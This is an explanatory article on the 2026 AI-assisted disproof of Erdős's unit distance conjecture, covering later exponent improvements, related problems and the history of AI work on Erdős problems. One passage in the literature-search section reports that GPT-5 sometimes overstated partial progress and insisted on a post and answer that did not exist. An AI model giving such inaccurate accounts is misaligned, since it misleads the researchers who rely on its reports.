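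Emmerich first kept Sawin's 13 ramified primes. A greedy method that took the auxiliary primes in order of gain per unit of budget gave δ = 0.015172. An evolution strategy then made random whole-number changes to the auxiliary primes, powers and radius, repaired any candidate that violated the constraints, and kept the best. It reached 0.015263 after 23,064 evaluations, which took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. In joint work with Cordella, the same framework gave an exponent of 1.031 with 67 ramified primes. Using more ramified primes therefore increased the exponent far more than refining the other parameters did.

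A larger exponent does not mean more unit distances for a given number of points. Every field in Sawin's construction contains the square roots of all the ramified primes. In his own example, this makes the degree of the field's totally real part at least 2^13, so his sets have more than 10^27,000 points. In nor's example, the degree is at least 2^81, and the number of points has more than 10^26 digits.

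### Changes to the proof

With the formula unchanged, these searches all stopped just below 1.032. Going further meant changing the proof.

On 22 May spiderduckpig claimed an exponent of 1.03335, using a weighted form of the Golod–Shafarevich criterion similar to the finer version that Hajir and colleagues used. The weighted form allows more auxiliary primes.

On the same day, Naslund combined this idea with three others in a MathOverflow answer and reached an exponent of 1.03447. The first was a sharper estimate for the value of an L-function that enters the relative class number. The second was to use the overlap of two windows to count the steps that stay in the window. The third was to refine the pigeonhole step with the narrow class group, a version of the class group that also tracks signs. A correction about two days later raised the exponent to 1.03467.

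Sawin had kept the packing argument to bound the number of points, although he noted that its bound is far larger than the average number of points in the window. Naslund then replaced that bound with one based on the volume of a lattice cell, which raised the exponent to 1.03583 with only 39 ramified primes. This work was partly Naslund's own and partly from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

Tseng's MathOverflow answer of 25 May gives a smaller exponent, 1.03158935, but applies to all sufficiently large n. Sawin's theorem gives sets only for some arbitrarily large n. The degrees in his towers are powers of 2, so there can be wide gaps between the sizes of the sets. He showed that suitable sets exist for at least about N^(3δ/2) of the numbers up to N, which is only N^0.021 for his value of δ. With AI assistance, Tseng closed the gaps using a finer selection of prime ideals and a covering argument.

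| Date (2026) | Author | Exponent | Method | AI help | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI | above 1, no value | Many split primes, cubic towers | The model's own proof | Outside mathematicians |
| 20 May | Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6.24 × 10^−38 | One split prime | Simplified from the model's proof | Human-verified version |
| 20 May | Sawin | 1.014114 | Every step tightened | None mentioned | Emmerich reproduced the arithmetic |
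| 21 May | nor | 1.03172 | 81 ramified primes | GPT 5.5 Pro | Public script and an independent check |
| 21 May | mlewko | 1.03184 | 74 ramified primes | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Listed as unverified |
| 22 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03335 | Weighted relations | None mentioned | Listed as unverified |
| 24 May | Naslund | 1.03467 | Three further changes to the proof | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Listed as unverified |
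| 25 May | Tseng | 1.03159 | Holds for all large n | Yes | Public certificate, listed as unverified |
| 25 May | Naslund | 1.03583 | Cell volume replaces packing | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Listed as unverified |
| June | Emmerich | 1.01526 | Evolution strategy, 13 ramified primes | None mentioned | Public verification code |

(The dates of Naslund's revisions are approximate.)

### The record in December 2026

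The largest gain reported by December 2026 is more than 0.036, from June updates to the MathOverflow discussion. Emmerich mentioned these updates without giving an exact value, and cautioned that some of the newer certificates might depart from Sawin's original conditions. In July, Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* gave 0.03583 as the current lower bound on the gain.

Other sources are more conservative. The page on the exponent belongs to *A curated collection of optimization constants*, whose front table lists 1.014, followed by 1.03583 in brackets with an asterisk. In November, *Erdős Distance Results for k-Degenerate Graphs with m Edges* (2026) still cited only OpenAI's n^(1+δ) for a fixed δ.

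The strongest exponent with a complete published proof is Sawin's 1.014. An exponent of about 1.0318 follows from that proof with little further risk of error, because nor and mlewko changed only the numbers, and anyone who accepts Sawin's theorem can confirm the result by running a short program. nor, who has no formal training in algebraic number theory, at first called the result tentative but later added that an independent check had found the proof sound. Naslund's 1.03583 also depends on new versions of several lemmas, so a program that checks the final division is not enough to confirm it.

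In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison submitted a statement in the proof language Lean that concerns the strong form of the conjecture and specifies no exponent, so formal verification of the disproof does not settle any of these values.

### The ceiling of the method

At Thomas Bloom's suggestion, Sawin also asked how large an exponent his argument could give. He proved that the exponent from his general formula cannot exceed 1 + 1/4.116, or about 1.243, for any choice of fields, primes, powers and radius. The formula therefore cannot give a lower bound that matches the upper bound of 4/3.

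The proof assumes the best possible conditions for the construction. The relative class number is taken to be 1, its smallest possible value, so the pigeonhole step loses almost nothing. Every ordinary prime p is also assumed to split into f prime ideals of norm p in L, each of which splits again in K. It then remains only to determine which primes and powers are worth using, given the points they add.

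For a target gain of 1/4.116, a power of a prime is worth including only if 4.116 times what it adds to the logarithm of the number of neighbours exceeds what it adds to log n. The best powers are 5 for the prime 2, 3 for the prime 3, 2 for the prime 5, and 1 for each of 7, 11, 13 and 17. Larger primes fail this test. The best radius is 5.116. In the same halved units as before, the ratio is about 2.96/12.19, or 0.243, compared with Sawin's actual 3.8822/275.055.

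The ceiling of 1.243 does not automatically apply to Naslund's version, because Sawin explicitly set aside possible improvements to the two lemmas behind his formula, and Naslund's changes affect both. It also places no limit on other kinds of constructions. *Erdős unit distance exponent* describes the ceiling more broadly, as a limit on the whole method of combining lattices with the pigeonhole principle.

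The true limit for Sawin's own formula may be well below 1.243, because fields with so many small split primes may not be able to have such a small relative class number. Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument suggests this, since it uses small split primes to show that a class group must have many classes. A proof would need a lower bound for the relative class number, which is difficult because nobody has ruled out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1 that could make class numbers unusually small. Sawin thought the problem might be easier for fields with many small split primes, and suggested assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which excludes Siegel zeros, as another way to lower the 1.243 ceiling.

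## What the disproof settles and what it leaves open

The unit distance conjecture is false in both its forms. A stronger conjecture, associated with Erdős and Peter Fishburn, about how many points of a set can be equally far from each of its members, is also false. The growth rate of ν(n) is still unknown, but its exponent lies between about 1.014 and 4/3.

### Equidistant neighbours

In the Erdős–Fishburn conjecture, the distance can vary from point to point. Its weak form is that every set of n points contains a point with at most n^(o(1)) of the others on any one circle centered on it. Refuting this requires a fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of n points in which every point has at least n^δ others at the same distance from it.

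OpenAI's theorem concerns only the average number of neighbours per point, so some points in its sets might have few, but we can delete points until every remaining point has many. If a set has n points and M ≥ n^(1+δ) unit distance pairs, we repeatedly delete any point with fewer than M/n remaining neighbours. Deleting all n points would remove all M pairs, but each deletion removes fewer than M/n, so the process must stop while some points remain. Each of these has at least M/n ≥ n^δ neighbours among the rest.

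If N points are left, then N ≤ n, so each has at least N^δ neighbours. N is also larger than n^δ, so the sets of remaining points become arbitrarily large as n grows, and the conjecture fails.

### How many n the construction reaches

OpenAI stated its result for "infinitely many values of n", which on its own would allow ν(n) to fall back to the conjectured size between those values. Sawin counted at least about N^(3δ/2) suitable values of n up to N, and the reasoning behind that count helps to rule out such a fallback.

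For every sufficiently large power of 2, Sawin's towers contain a totally real field of that degree. A field of degree f gives a set of at most X^f points, for some constant X, with an average of at least a constant times X^(δf) neighbours per point. If N is large and f is the largest power of 2 for which X^f ≤ N, then X^(2f) > N. Hence X^f > N^(1/2), and the average is at least a constant times N^(δ/2).

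The set might have far fewer than N points, but Sawin used the known upper bound to limit how few. Since ν(n) is at most of order n^(4/3), points in a set of n have at most about n^(1/3) neighbours on average. An average of N^(δ/2) therefore requires at least about N^(3δ/2) points. A random selection of half the points or more still has many unit distance pairs, which gives Sawin's count.

The counterexamples are less rare than that count makes them seem. If a set has far fewer than N points, one can place separate copies of it until too few points remain for another copy, then put the remaining points anywhere. The average number of neighbours falls by at most half. So ν(N) ≥ cN^(1+δ/2) for every large N, where c is a positive constant. With Sawin's δ, the exponent is about 1.007. The conjectured bound therefore fails for all large n, although the exponent guaranteed for every n is smaller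 than the one for the best n.

### Why the upper bound is hard to lower

László Székely found a short proof of the n^(4/3) bound, which Morrison outlines in *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*. Székely draws a unit circle around each of the n points and ignores circles that pass through fewer than three of the points. The points on each remaining circle cut it into arcs that link consecutive points. M unit distance pairs give 2M cases of a point lying on a circle. The ignored circles account for at most 2n of these, so at least 2M − 2n arcs remain. Two points lie together on at most two unit circles, so at most two arcs join the same two points. Keeping one arc for each joined pair leaves at least M − n arcs.

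Any drawing of n points with e links, where e is at least 4n, has at least e³/(64n²) crossings. The arcs cross only where the circles do, and n circles cross at most n(n − 1) times. Together, these bounds give e ≤ 4n^(4/3), so M is at most 4n^(4/3) + n.

The proof uses almost nothing about circles except that two of them meet in at most two points. Shifted copies of a parabola also have this property, and for them the bound is the best possible. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Tao replaced the circle with the parabola y = x² and counted pairs of points whose difference lies on it. The points can be the integer points in a rectangle about n^(1/3) wide and n^(2/3) high. The steps (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9) and so on lie on the parabola, and from a typical point a fixed share of them stay inside the rectangle. For a million points in a 100 by 10,000 rectangle, this gives 41,167,500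 pairs. As n grows, the number approaches 5/12 of n^(4/3).

The region between the parabolas y = 1 − x² and y = x² − 1 is convex and symmetric about the origin, so it is the unit ball of a norm. In this norm, suitable rectangles of lattice points have on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances, the same rate as for Valtr's norm. A proof of a better upper bound for ordinary distance would therefore have to use something special to the circle. The disproof uses the arithmetic of numbers of absolute value 1 to create unit distances, but it is not clear how that arithmetic could help limit them.

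Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, tried to show that n^(4/3) is not attained. Senger assumed that it is and tried to follow the crossing argument backwards to a contradiction. A set with that many unit distances must have on the order of n² crossings, within a constant factor of both limits. Senger worked on this mostly between 2015 and 2021, got stuck, and released the unfinished work on 27 May 2026 because of the renewed interest in the problem.

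In July, Tao still gave 4/3 as the exponent in the best upper bound and considered it extremely difficult to improve. Since 1984, only the constant factor has changed, most recently in work by Péter Ágoston and Dömötör Pálvölgyi. Morrison writes that the true growth rate is widely conjectured to be much closer to the upper bound than to the known lower bounds, but cites nobody for this.

### Distinct distances

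The most obvious problem to try next was finding the smallest number of different distances that n points can determine. Erdős's grid has about n/√(log n), and he conjectured that no set has fewer by more than a constant factor. Guth and Katz's lower bound of n/log n already fixes the exponent of n at 1, so a new construction could reduce the grid's count by at most a factor of about √(log n). *Quadratic distances in even dimensions over prime fields* (Pham, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) still cited Guth and Katz for the lower bound.

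In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin explained why the new method faces serious difficulties here. The grid has few distinct distances because many whole numbers are not sums of two squares. If a prime of the form 4k + 3 divides a number an odd number of times, that number cannot be a squared distance in the grid. The prime 3 excludes a quarter of all whole numbers, and in general such a prime p reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 1 + 1/p.

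The same happens in a CM field K = L(i), where the excluding primes are the prime ideals of L that stay prime in K. Let f be the degree of L. If the points have absolute value at most R in every embedding, there are about (πR²)^f/√Δ_K of them, where Δ_K is the absolute discriminant of K. Their squared distances are integers of L of size at most 4R² in every embedding, so there are about (4R²)^f/√Δ_L candidates. But before any exclusions, the candidates outnumber the points by a factor of (4/π)^f × √(Δ_K/Δ_L), which grows exponentially with f. The excluding primes would have to reduce the number of candidates by more than this factor.

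They are much too weak to do so. Even if all 78,498 primes below a million split completely in L and the resulting ideals all stayed prime in K, they would reduce the number of candidates by a factor of only about 15 per degree. Using the Golod–Shafarevich criterion to make that many primes split requires more than 560 ramified primes, which raise the penalty to more than 10^400 per degree. In the unit distance problem, the same number of split primes would supply 2^78,498 choices per degree, or about 10^23,630.

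### Unit distances in three dimensions

In three-dimensional space, a suitably scaled grid of n points already has at least on the order of n^(4/3) unit distances. A ball of radius n^(1/3) contains on the order of n integer points, which form about n² pairs. Their squared distances are whole numbers of at most order n^(2/3), so some distance must occur at least on the order of n^(4/3) times. Choosing the distance well adds a factor of log log n, which comes from the arithmetic of sums of three squares. In the plane, the same averaging gives only order n.

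To improve on this, Sawin considered points with three coordinates in a totally real field. Their squared length is given by a quadratic form, which is a polynomial such as x² + y² + z² in which every term has degree 2. The number of vectors of a given length depends on the value of an L-function, which is a product over prime ideals. A prime ideal of norm q contributes a factor of 1/(1 − 1/q) if it splits in a certain quadratic extension, and 1/(1 + 1/q) if it stays prime. Each ideal that splits therefore increases the product only a little, as with distinct distances, and here the ideals that stay prime also reduce it. The product would again have to outweigh discriminants that grow exponentially with the degree of the field.

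Victor Wang noted a different link with number theory when distance in k dimensions is defined by k-th powers instead of squares. For grids, the unit distance problem then becomes the question of how many ways a whole number can be written as a sum of k k-th powers. For k = 2, this count grows more slowly than any positive power of the number. Kurt Mahler showed that this is false for k = 3, and Wang said the question is open for k ≥ 4.

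### The sum-product conjecture

The method had its first major success outside geometry. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two members and AA the set of all products of two members. If A consists of the whole numbers from 1 to n, there are only 2n − 1 sums, but the number of products is n² divided by a factor that grows more slowly than any positive power of n. If A consists of the first n powers of 2, there are 2n − 1 products and n(n + 1)/2 sums. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that at least one of the two sets always has at least |A|^(2−o(1)) members, where |A| is the size of A.

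Before the end of May 2026, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) disproved this for sets of real numbers in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. They constructed arbitrarily large sets A for which neither A + A nor AA has more than |A|^(2−c) members, for a fixed c > 0. A rough calculation gave c = 0.00000087. The best lower bound for the larger of A + A and AA has an exponent of about 1.3356, so the gap between the bounds is wide in this problem too.

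OpenAI's disproof had inspired them to reconsider number fields of high degree, but they started from an older example by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley. Balog and Wooley multiplied every member of a short geometric progression by every member of an interval. The resulting set has fewer sums and products than usual, but only by a logarithmic factor, because a geometric progression spreads out exponentially.

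In a totally real field L of degree f, units can replace the geometric progression. By Dirichlet's theorem, their logarithms form a lattice with f − 1 dimensions, so there are many units of moderate size. Let G be the set of units whose absolute value lies between e^(−Y) and e^Y in every embedding. Let P be the set of integers of L that lie close to a large number X in every embedding, and let A consist of all products gp with g in G and p in P. The argument then compares sizes, with C standing for a constant that may change from line to line:

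- G has on the order of (cY)^(f−1) members for some c > 0, and GG has at most C^f times as many. So AA has at most C^f × |A|²/|G| members. If Y is a large enough constant, this is less than |A|²/2^f.
- Multiplying by a member of G enlarges a number by a factor of at most e^Y in any embedding. So all sums lie in a box with sides of order e^Y × X, and A + A has at most (C × e^Y)^f × |A| members.
- With Y fixed, a large enough constant X makes the factor in front of |A| smaller than any chosen small power of |A|.

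|A| grows exponentially with f, so the factor 2^f is a fixed power of |A|. An exponential surplus of steps became a power of n in the same way in the unit distance proof.

The count also requires that different pairs (g, p) give different products. If two products were equal, the ratio of their two p's would be a unit close to 1 in every embedding. Bloom and colleagues proved a lemma that a unit u whose absolute values all lie between 0.618 and 1.618 must be 1 or −1. For such a unit, u² + 1/u² − 2 is at least 0 and less than 1 in every embedding. This number is an integer of L, so if it were not 0, the product of its values in all embeddings would be a whole number strictly between 0 and 1, which is impossible. The AI model GPT-5.5 Pro suggested the lemma. The mathematicians also used it as a sounding board early on, but described the proof as otherwise almost entirely human.

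This proof needs only fields of growing degree with a bounded root discriminant. This bound also keeps the lattice of units dense enough. Unlike the unit distance proof, it needs no split primes or pigeonhole step with ideal classes.

Erdős also conjectured that, for a finite set A of integers, either the sums of k members or the products of k members must number nearly |A|^k. Bloom and colleagues found sets for which both numbers are at most |A| raised to a constant times log k/log log k, an exponent far below k when k is large. Their construction also works in finite fields with p elements, where p is prime, for sets larger than a fixed power of p.

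The original case, in which A consists of whole numbers, remained open. The degree of the fields grows like log |A|, so the counterexamples do not fit into any one field. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved in October that sets of this type cannot give counterexamples in a fixed field. The number of units in such a field grows only like a power of Y. Reducing the number of products by a factor of a power of |A| would therefore require Y to be a power of |A|, which would spread the sums over an exponentially large range. Lemley and Chew showed that the number of sums then approaches |A|²/2, the largest possible.

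### Further constructions

In June, Cosmin Pohoata used more primes and higher degrees in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* to refute a conjecture of György Elekes. The conjecture concerns how few values a polynomial f(x, y) can take when x and y range over finite sets of numbers. For example, x + y takes few values when both sets are the same arithmetic progression, and xy takes few when both are the same geometric progression. Elekes had conjectured that all polynomials without a hidden additive or multiplicative form take nearly as many values as there are pairs (x, y). Pohoata's counterexample is x + y + (x − y)².

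Another June paper, *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026), covers products of shifted sets, as well as the set AA + A of all numbers ab + c with a, b and c in A.

*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) is closer to geometry. The problem is to place n points in a square with side 1, and draw a line through each, so that every point is as far as possible from all the other lines. The paper constructs examples in which these distances are all at least n^(−2/3−ε), for any ε > 0. An earlier theorem rules out an exponent better than −2/3, so the answer is now known up to factors smaller than any power of n. Over the whole numbers, the construction needs large sets in which no two members differ by a perfect square, and the known sets are not large enough. Working over a totally real field of high degree avoids this obstacle.

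All of these constructions multiply a small advantage many times. *A combinatorial large sieve for Sidon sets, distances, and norm forms* (2026) describes the advantage as arising modulo a single prime. For example, squares occupy only about half of the remainders modulo an odd prime. In a field of high degree, the same advantage recurs at every prime ideal above a split prime. The paper predicts many more constructions of this kind in combinatorics, number theory and discrete geometry.

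### What geometers learned

When Thomas Bloom assesses an AI-generated proof, he asks whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem. In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, he answered "a moderated yes" for this one. The disproof showed that number theory bears on such questions much more than geometers had suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep. He expected number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry within months.

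His reservation was that the proof "does not introduce any powerful new geometric tools". It also lacks the kind of unexpected structural result that proving the conjecture would probably have required. By contrast, Gowers recalled, Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances brought new tools into combinatorial geometry, which then led to the solution of many further problems.

The work that followed in 2026 fits both parts of Bloom's answer. He co-authored the first new counterexample, which appeared within days, and others followed in June. These papers show how to build sets with special properties, but they do not explain what a set with many unit distances must look like. Knowing this could help to lower the upper bound.

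## OpenAI's withdrawn Erdős claim of October 2025

In October 2025, seven months before the disproof, an OpenAI vice president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found solutions to all ten that mathematicians had already published, some of them decades earlier. The post was taken down after Thomas Bloom, whose website had listed the problems as open, objected to it.

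### What "open" means on the website

Bloom began Erdős Problems as a list for his own use. Erdős had spread his questions over more than 1,500 papers and many letters, and Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones were solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he started collecting them in early 2023 and used ChatGPT to write the site's code, thinking that perhaps nobody else would visit. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues counted 1,105 problems on the site at the end of October 2025, of which 685 were open (*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, 2025).

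Bloom explains on the site that he wants his list to include all the interesting problems, such as those for which Erdős offered money. He leaves out questions that make sense only inside a long technical paper. The listed problems range from minor curiosities to central questions of number theory and combinatorics.

According to a disclaimer on Erdős Problems, a problem's open status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website". He may not know of an existing solution, and he asks readers to search the literature before spending much effort on a problem. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the search behind the October claim, said the "open" label means roughly that at least one professional has looked for a published solution online and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to others before discovering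 that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in a paper called "On a problem of P. Erdős".

People were already finding old solutions before GPT-5's release. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, in some cases because someone had rediscovered or verified an earlier proof. Bloom wrote in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that the site now takes each problem's status from a wiki that others can update, although he still sets the colour that marks a problem as open or solved.

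### From a literature search to a breakthrough

The search began with problem 339, which Sawhney came across one evening in October. It concerns a set A for which every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a positive share of all whole numbers. Sawhney thought this looked too easy to be open. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* quotes him as saying that when he asked ChatGPT, "it just told me there was a reference".

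He then contacted Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5 every problem the site listed as open and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. The search found published solutions to ten problems, including problem 339.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) traced how the description changed from one post on X to the next. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". He put the word "solved" in quotation marks and explained that the model had realized someone solved problem 339 twenty years earlier. Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open" and "significant partial progress" on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science at the time, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved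 Erdős problems". He added that all of them had been open for decades.

Bubeck's first post was accurate, and Sellke's was accurate if "open" is read in the site's sense. Weil's post was false, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder criticized Bubeck in particular for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" even though he knew what the model had done.

Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found references he did not know about, and that the "open" label meant only that he had not seen a solution. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, wrote, "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that by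 20 October Weil's post was gone and OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologized.

Some of the criticism wrongly blamed the model. In a Bloomberg column two days later, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had pointed Sawhney to a reference, as Bubeck had said in his first post, and the false claim of originality came from people at OpenAI.

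### What the search was good for

Bloom himself called the model's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration. In November, Sawhney and Sellke gave a fuller account in the paper by Bubeck and colleagues, and their examples support his view. Problem 339, for example, comes from a 100-page article by Erdős and Ronald Graham that has roughly 700 citations. Anyone looking for a solution by hand would have had to work out which of those papers were relevant.

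Problem 515 was harder to look up. The question is whether, for certain functions f of a complex variable, there is a path to infinity along which ∫|f(z)|^(−λ) dz is finite for every λ > 0. A 1984 paper settles it by proving a more general theorem about a different class of functions. The paper doesn't mention Erdős or his question, so a search for the problem's wording would have missed it.

Problem 1043 concerns the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. Erdős and two co-authors asked whether this region always has a shadow of length at most 2 in some direction. In a 1961 paper, Christian Pommerenke gave an example whose shadow is longer than 2.386 in every direction. The example appears in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the paper's published review doesn't mention it. Most of the argument is in an earlier article in German. GPT-5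 translated and explained the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could check them.

In one case GPT-5 also supplied a missing step. Problem 750 is to find a certain kind of network in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. An existing paper had shown that nearly all of the m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either. The missing step was that the larger group then has nearly m/2 points, which gives a partial answer to Erdős's question.

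Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references in this search, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. It was less reliable on a problem about error-correcting codes in the same paper. It insisted that one of the researchers had already posted the question on a website and received an answer, but there was no such post or answer.

The November account lists ten published solutions, partial results on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of one more. It also includes one new result, which settled problem 848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with earlier suggestions from three commenters on the website.

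Bloom and Terence Tao also began posting reports on the site when AI models searched for a solution to a problem and found none. Such a report makes wasted effort less likely, though it doesn't prove that no solution exists.

### The first new proofs

Most of the early attempts at new proofs came from amateurs and students. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving ChatGPT batches of Erdős problems. They found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier.

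On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved without human help and before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked the site's users to search the literature more carefully.

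Their next attempt was more successful. On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic. Nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao called the result a milestone, saying AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some feedback on a first attempt.

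The result was still modest. Erdős's original wording allowed trivial solutions, so contributors to the website had to work out what he meant. This was partly why nobody had addressed the problem directly before. Carl Pomerance then released a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve it, as Tao pointed out.

Later in January, a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to examine 700 problems the site listed as open. They solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. By February, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems from open to solved since October. Most of this help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had found a valid original proof with little human input.

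Few mathematicians were impressed by the problems themselves. Tao described the ones AI had solved so far as "easier", in the words of the Rényi Institute's *Terence Tao on the Enduring Relevance of Erdős Problems* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said solving an Erdős problem often has no broader implications. Daniel Litt, who later contributed to the companion paper, thought parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result.

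Problem 1196, which Price gave to GPT-5.4 Pro in April, was harder. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. A set's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) over all its members n. For example, the set {2, 5, 9, 21} scores about 0.91, and the set of all primes scores about 1.64. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set scores higher than the primes, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in his doctoral thesis in 2022. Problem 1196 is about primitive sets with only large members. Erdős thought their highest possible score should approach 1 as the smallest member grows. Lichtman had tried to prove this too and got stuck.

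Price knew none of this history and got the proof from a single prompt. Tao said the people who had worked on the problem all began with the same standard moves and so "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula well known in related areas but never tried on this kind of question. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that Tao and Lichtman already saw other uses for the method. Tao also thought the problem might have been easier than people had expected.

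Experts had to check this proof. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said that a specialist had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify such solutions, and he relied on Barreto to find people who could. To check each solution himself, Price gave it to a fresh copy of the chatbot and repeated this until the result looked right.

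Many other contributors had no such experts to turn to. Bloom complained of 100- to 200-page papers that an AI model had written and checked, and that no human had read or ever would. One alternative was to check proofs with software, which requires the problems to be written in formal logic. Another DeepMind team limited itself to open problems that people had already written in this form. It announced in May that its best AI agent had solved 9 of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

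### Bloom's top ten

The growing number of AI solutions led some people to conclude that all Erdős problems were, in Bloom's words, "inconsequential trivialities" that had remained open only because nobody had tried to solve them. On 16 April 2026 he responded with a post on his website, "Top 10 Erdős Problems", a title he called somewhat tongue in cheek. He wanted to show that mathematicians had studied many of the problems intensively for decades and had developed deep techniques in the process.

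The unit distance problem was the only one of the ten that Bloom took from discrete geometry. He had also considered the distinct distances problem, but Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely solved it, so unit distances made a better example of a natural open question. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually, but not within five weeks.

Later in the year, Bloom made a similar distinction between easy and hard problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark created with the research group Epoch AI. He chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, the best of five AI models, solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 resolved Erdős problems on 17 October 2026, up from 420 a year earlier.

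### From critic to co-author

In May 2026 OpenAI had outside mathematicians examine the unit distance proof before announcing the result, and it published their companion paper alongside it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* connected this outside validation with the company's earlier missteps. Sellke and Sawhney, who had been involved in the October episode and by then had taken leave to work at OpenAI, verified the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

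Bubeck told Timothy Gowers about the result on a Zoom call. The next morning Gowers, Bloom and the others who would write the companion paper received an email about it. Bloom's contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues covers the history of the problem, why people had missed the construction and how much it teaches geometers. He wrote there that it was "both surprising and impressive" for an AI to solve a problem of this calibre.

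## How the model produced the proof

OpenAI wrote in its paper that a completely automated process solved the problem. The model received an AI-written statement of the question, and an AI grading system rated its solution as correct with high confidence. Researchers and mathematicians at the company began to examine the solution carefully only after that. They used AI to help with a first check and a rewrite, then sent a draft to outside mathematicians.

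### The prompt

The paper reprints the full prompt, which defines ν(n). The model had to completely resolve the strong form of the conjecture by proving either the conjectured bound or its negation. The prompt describes both outcomes in similar detail and does not hint at which one mathematicians expected. It does not mention number fields or suggest any other method.

Partial progress did not count unless it implied one of the two statements. The prompt's examples of insufficient answers include special cases, heuristic evidence and even an upper bound of O(n^(4/3−ε)), which would have been the first improvement in the exponent since 1984. OpenAI explains in the paper that this rule does not reflect the mathematical value of such results. The rule made grading fairly simple, because the system only had to decide whether an answer proved one of the two statements.

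### The final response and the published paper

The model's final response takes up less than three pages. The paper, which is about 18 pages long, prints it verbatim, with some set brackets missing.

The response already contains all the main steps of the published proof: the cubic base field, the split primes, the sorting by ideal class, the shifted window, the projection and the bound on the number of points. It begins with the fields and ends with the points in the plane, while the paper puts the geometric half first so that readers know what properties the fields need before reaching the class field towers.

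Some steps in the response are very short. To bound the number of points, it shows that any two lattice points are at least a certain distance apart and then invokes "a packing argument", which the paper carries out in a separate lemma. The response names theorems, such as Chebotarev's and Minkowski's, but cites no publications. The paper has about thirty references and an appendix of definitions. The disproof of the Erdős–Fishburn conjecture and the comparison with Hajir and Maire's method appear only in the paper.

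### The rewritten chain of thought

OpenAI also published a document of more than fifty pages on the reasoning that led to this response. The document describes itself as "a rewritten summary of the chain of thought", and the announcement calls it abridged. It therefore does not show how long the model spent on each idea or how many ideas were left out, and its more vivid phrases may come from the rewriting. In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, Timothy Gowers also raised the possibility that a lot of additional thought lies behind each step the model wrote down.

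The document opens with a search for loopholes in the wording of the question. The model considers placing several copies of a known point set side by side, or adding isolated points, and finds that neither improves the exponent. It also goes through the standard tools for upper bounds, including crossing arguments, polynomial methods, Fourier analysis and rigidity, but none brings the exponent below 4/3.

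Several constructions fail as well:

- The sums of all selections from k vectors of length 1 give only about ½ n log₂ n unit distance pairs.
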